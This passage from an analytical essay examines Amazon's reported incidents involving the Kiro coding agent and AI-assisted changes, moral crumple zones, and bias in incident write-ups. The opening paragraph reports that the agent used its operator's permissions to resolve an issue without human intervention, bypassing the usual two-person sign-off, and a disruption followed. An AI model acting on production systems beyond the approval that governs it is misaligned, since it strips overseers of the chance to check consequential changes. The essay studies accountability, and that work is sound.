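Neither account describes a change that a second person had approved. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a short excerpt from other coverage, says that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people but had its operator's permissions. The Stack quotes an unnamed senior employee who said that engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. Because there was no approver, the case can't show an author and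 an approver each relying on the other to be careful. The engineers may instead have trusted the agent too much or not known how much access it had.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Three months later, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had begun requiring a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats this and quotes an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes. The requirement followed a week of problems on Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites reports of four high-severity incidents, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to the Financial Times, a reference to generative AI was removed from the briefing before the meeting that discussed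 the outages.

Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says the outages were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions.

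Given that denial, the reported rule can't be used as an example of a company that tried senior sign-off, or as evidence that sign-off works. The report may reflect a smaller change. Roytburg cites a note, obtained by CNBC, in which Amazon's Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the retail site. If the extra steps depended on how critical the system was, and not on whether an engineer had used AI, both the note and the denial could be accurate.

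In the incident that Amazon does describe, an engineer relied on an AI's advice. The company doesn't say in its statement whether a colleague approved what the engineer did, so the incident isn't evidence of how author and approver affected each other.

### Who absorbs the blame

Coverage of the December disruption raised the question, as GeekWire put it, of "who — or what —" is responsible when an agent's work goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had described a common answer in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by taking the force of a crash.

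Amazon's phrase "user error" partly fits this description, since it shifts attention from the agent to an engineer. But whoever sets an agent's permissions has real control over what it can do. The company also described weaknesses in its own systems and added safeguards, which suggests it didn't think one careless person was the whole problem.

Elish's argument is more troubling for approvers, because an organisation that calls the approver the real safeguard has chosen in advance who will take the blame. Whether that is fair depends on what the approver could do. The shop's approver, for example, could ask for the row count but could not run the query himself. An ownership statement can similarly leave an operator to take the blame for a change her manager gave her no time to test.

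### Why incident accounts mislead

Blame and hindsight also affect what people write after a failure. Once the guest orders are gone, counting them looks like the obvious check. Before the release, it was one of many possible checks, and most of the others would have found nothing. An investigator who knows the outcome may therefore mistake an ordinary division of work for carelessness. The Amazon employee quoted by The Stack called the outages "entirely foreseeable", which may be true, but a warning written beforehand would be better evidence.

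Incident accounts are also a skewed sample, because organisations write up failures far more often than uneventful releases. Suppose author and approver each leave the testing to the other in 60% of all changes, and that this makes no difference to safety. About 60% of failures would still involve it, and someone who read only the post-mortems would mistake it for the cause. Outages that involve AI also attract more attention than similar ones caused by a person's script, so press reports are a poor guide to how often agents are at fault.

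A convincing case of mutual reliance would need an approved change whose author left the testing to the approver, while the approver believed the author had done it. The incidents at Linear and MIT Open Learning come closer than Amazon's because colleagues had reviewed both changes, but in both cases people had run tests that missed the problem.

Researchers could avoid hindsight bias by asking the author and the approver, before release, what each thinks the other has checked. The answers would cover both the changes that went well and the few that failed.
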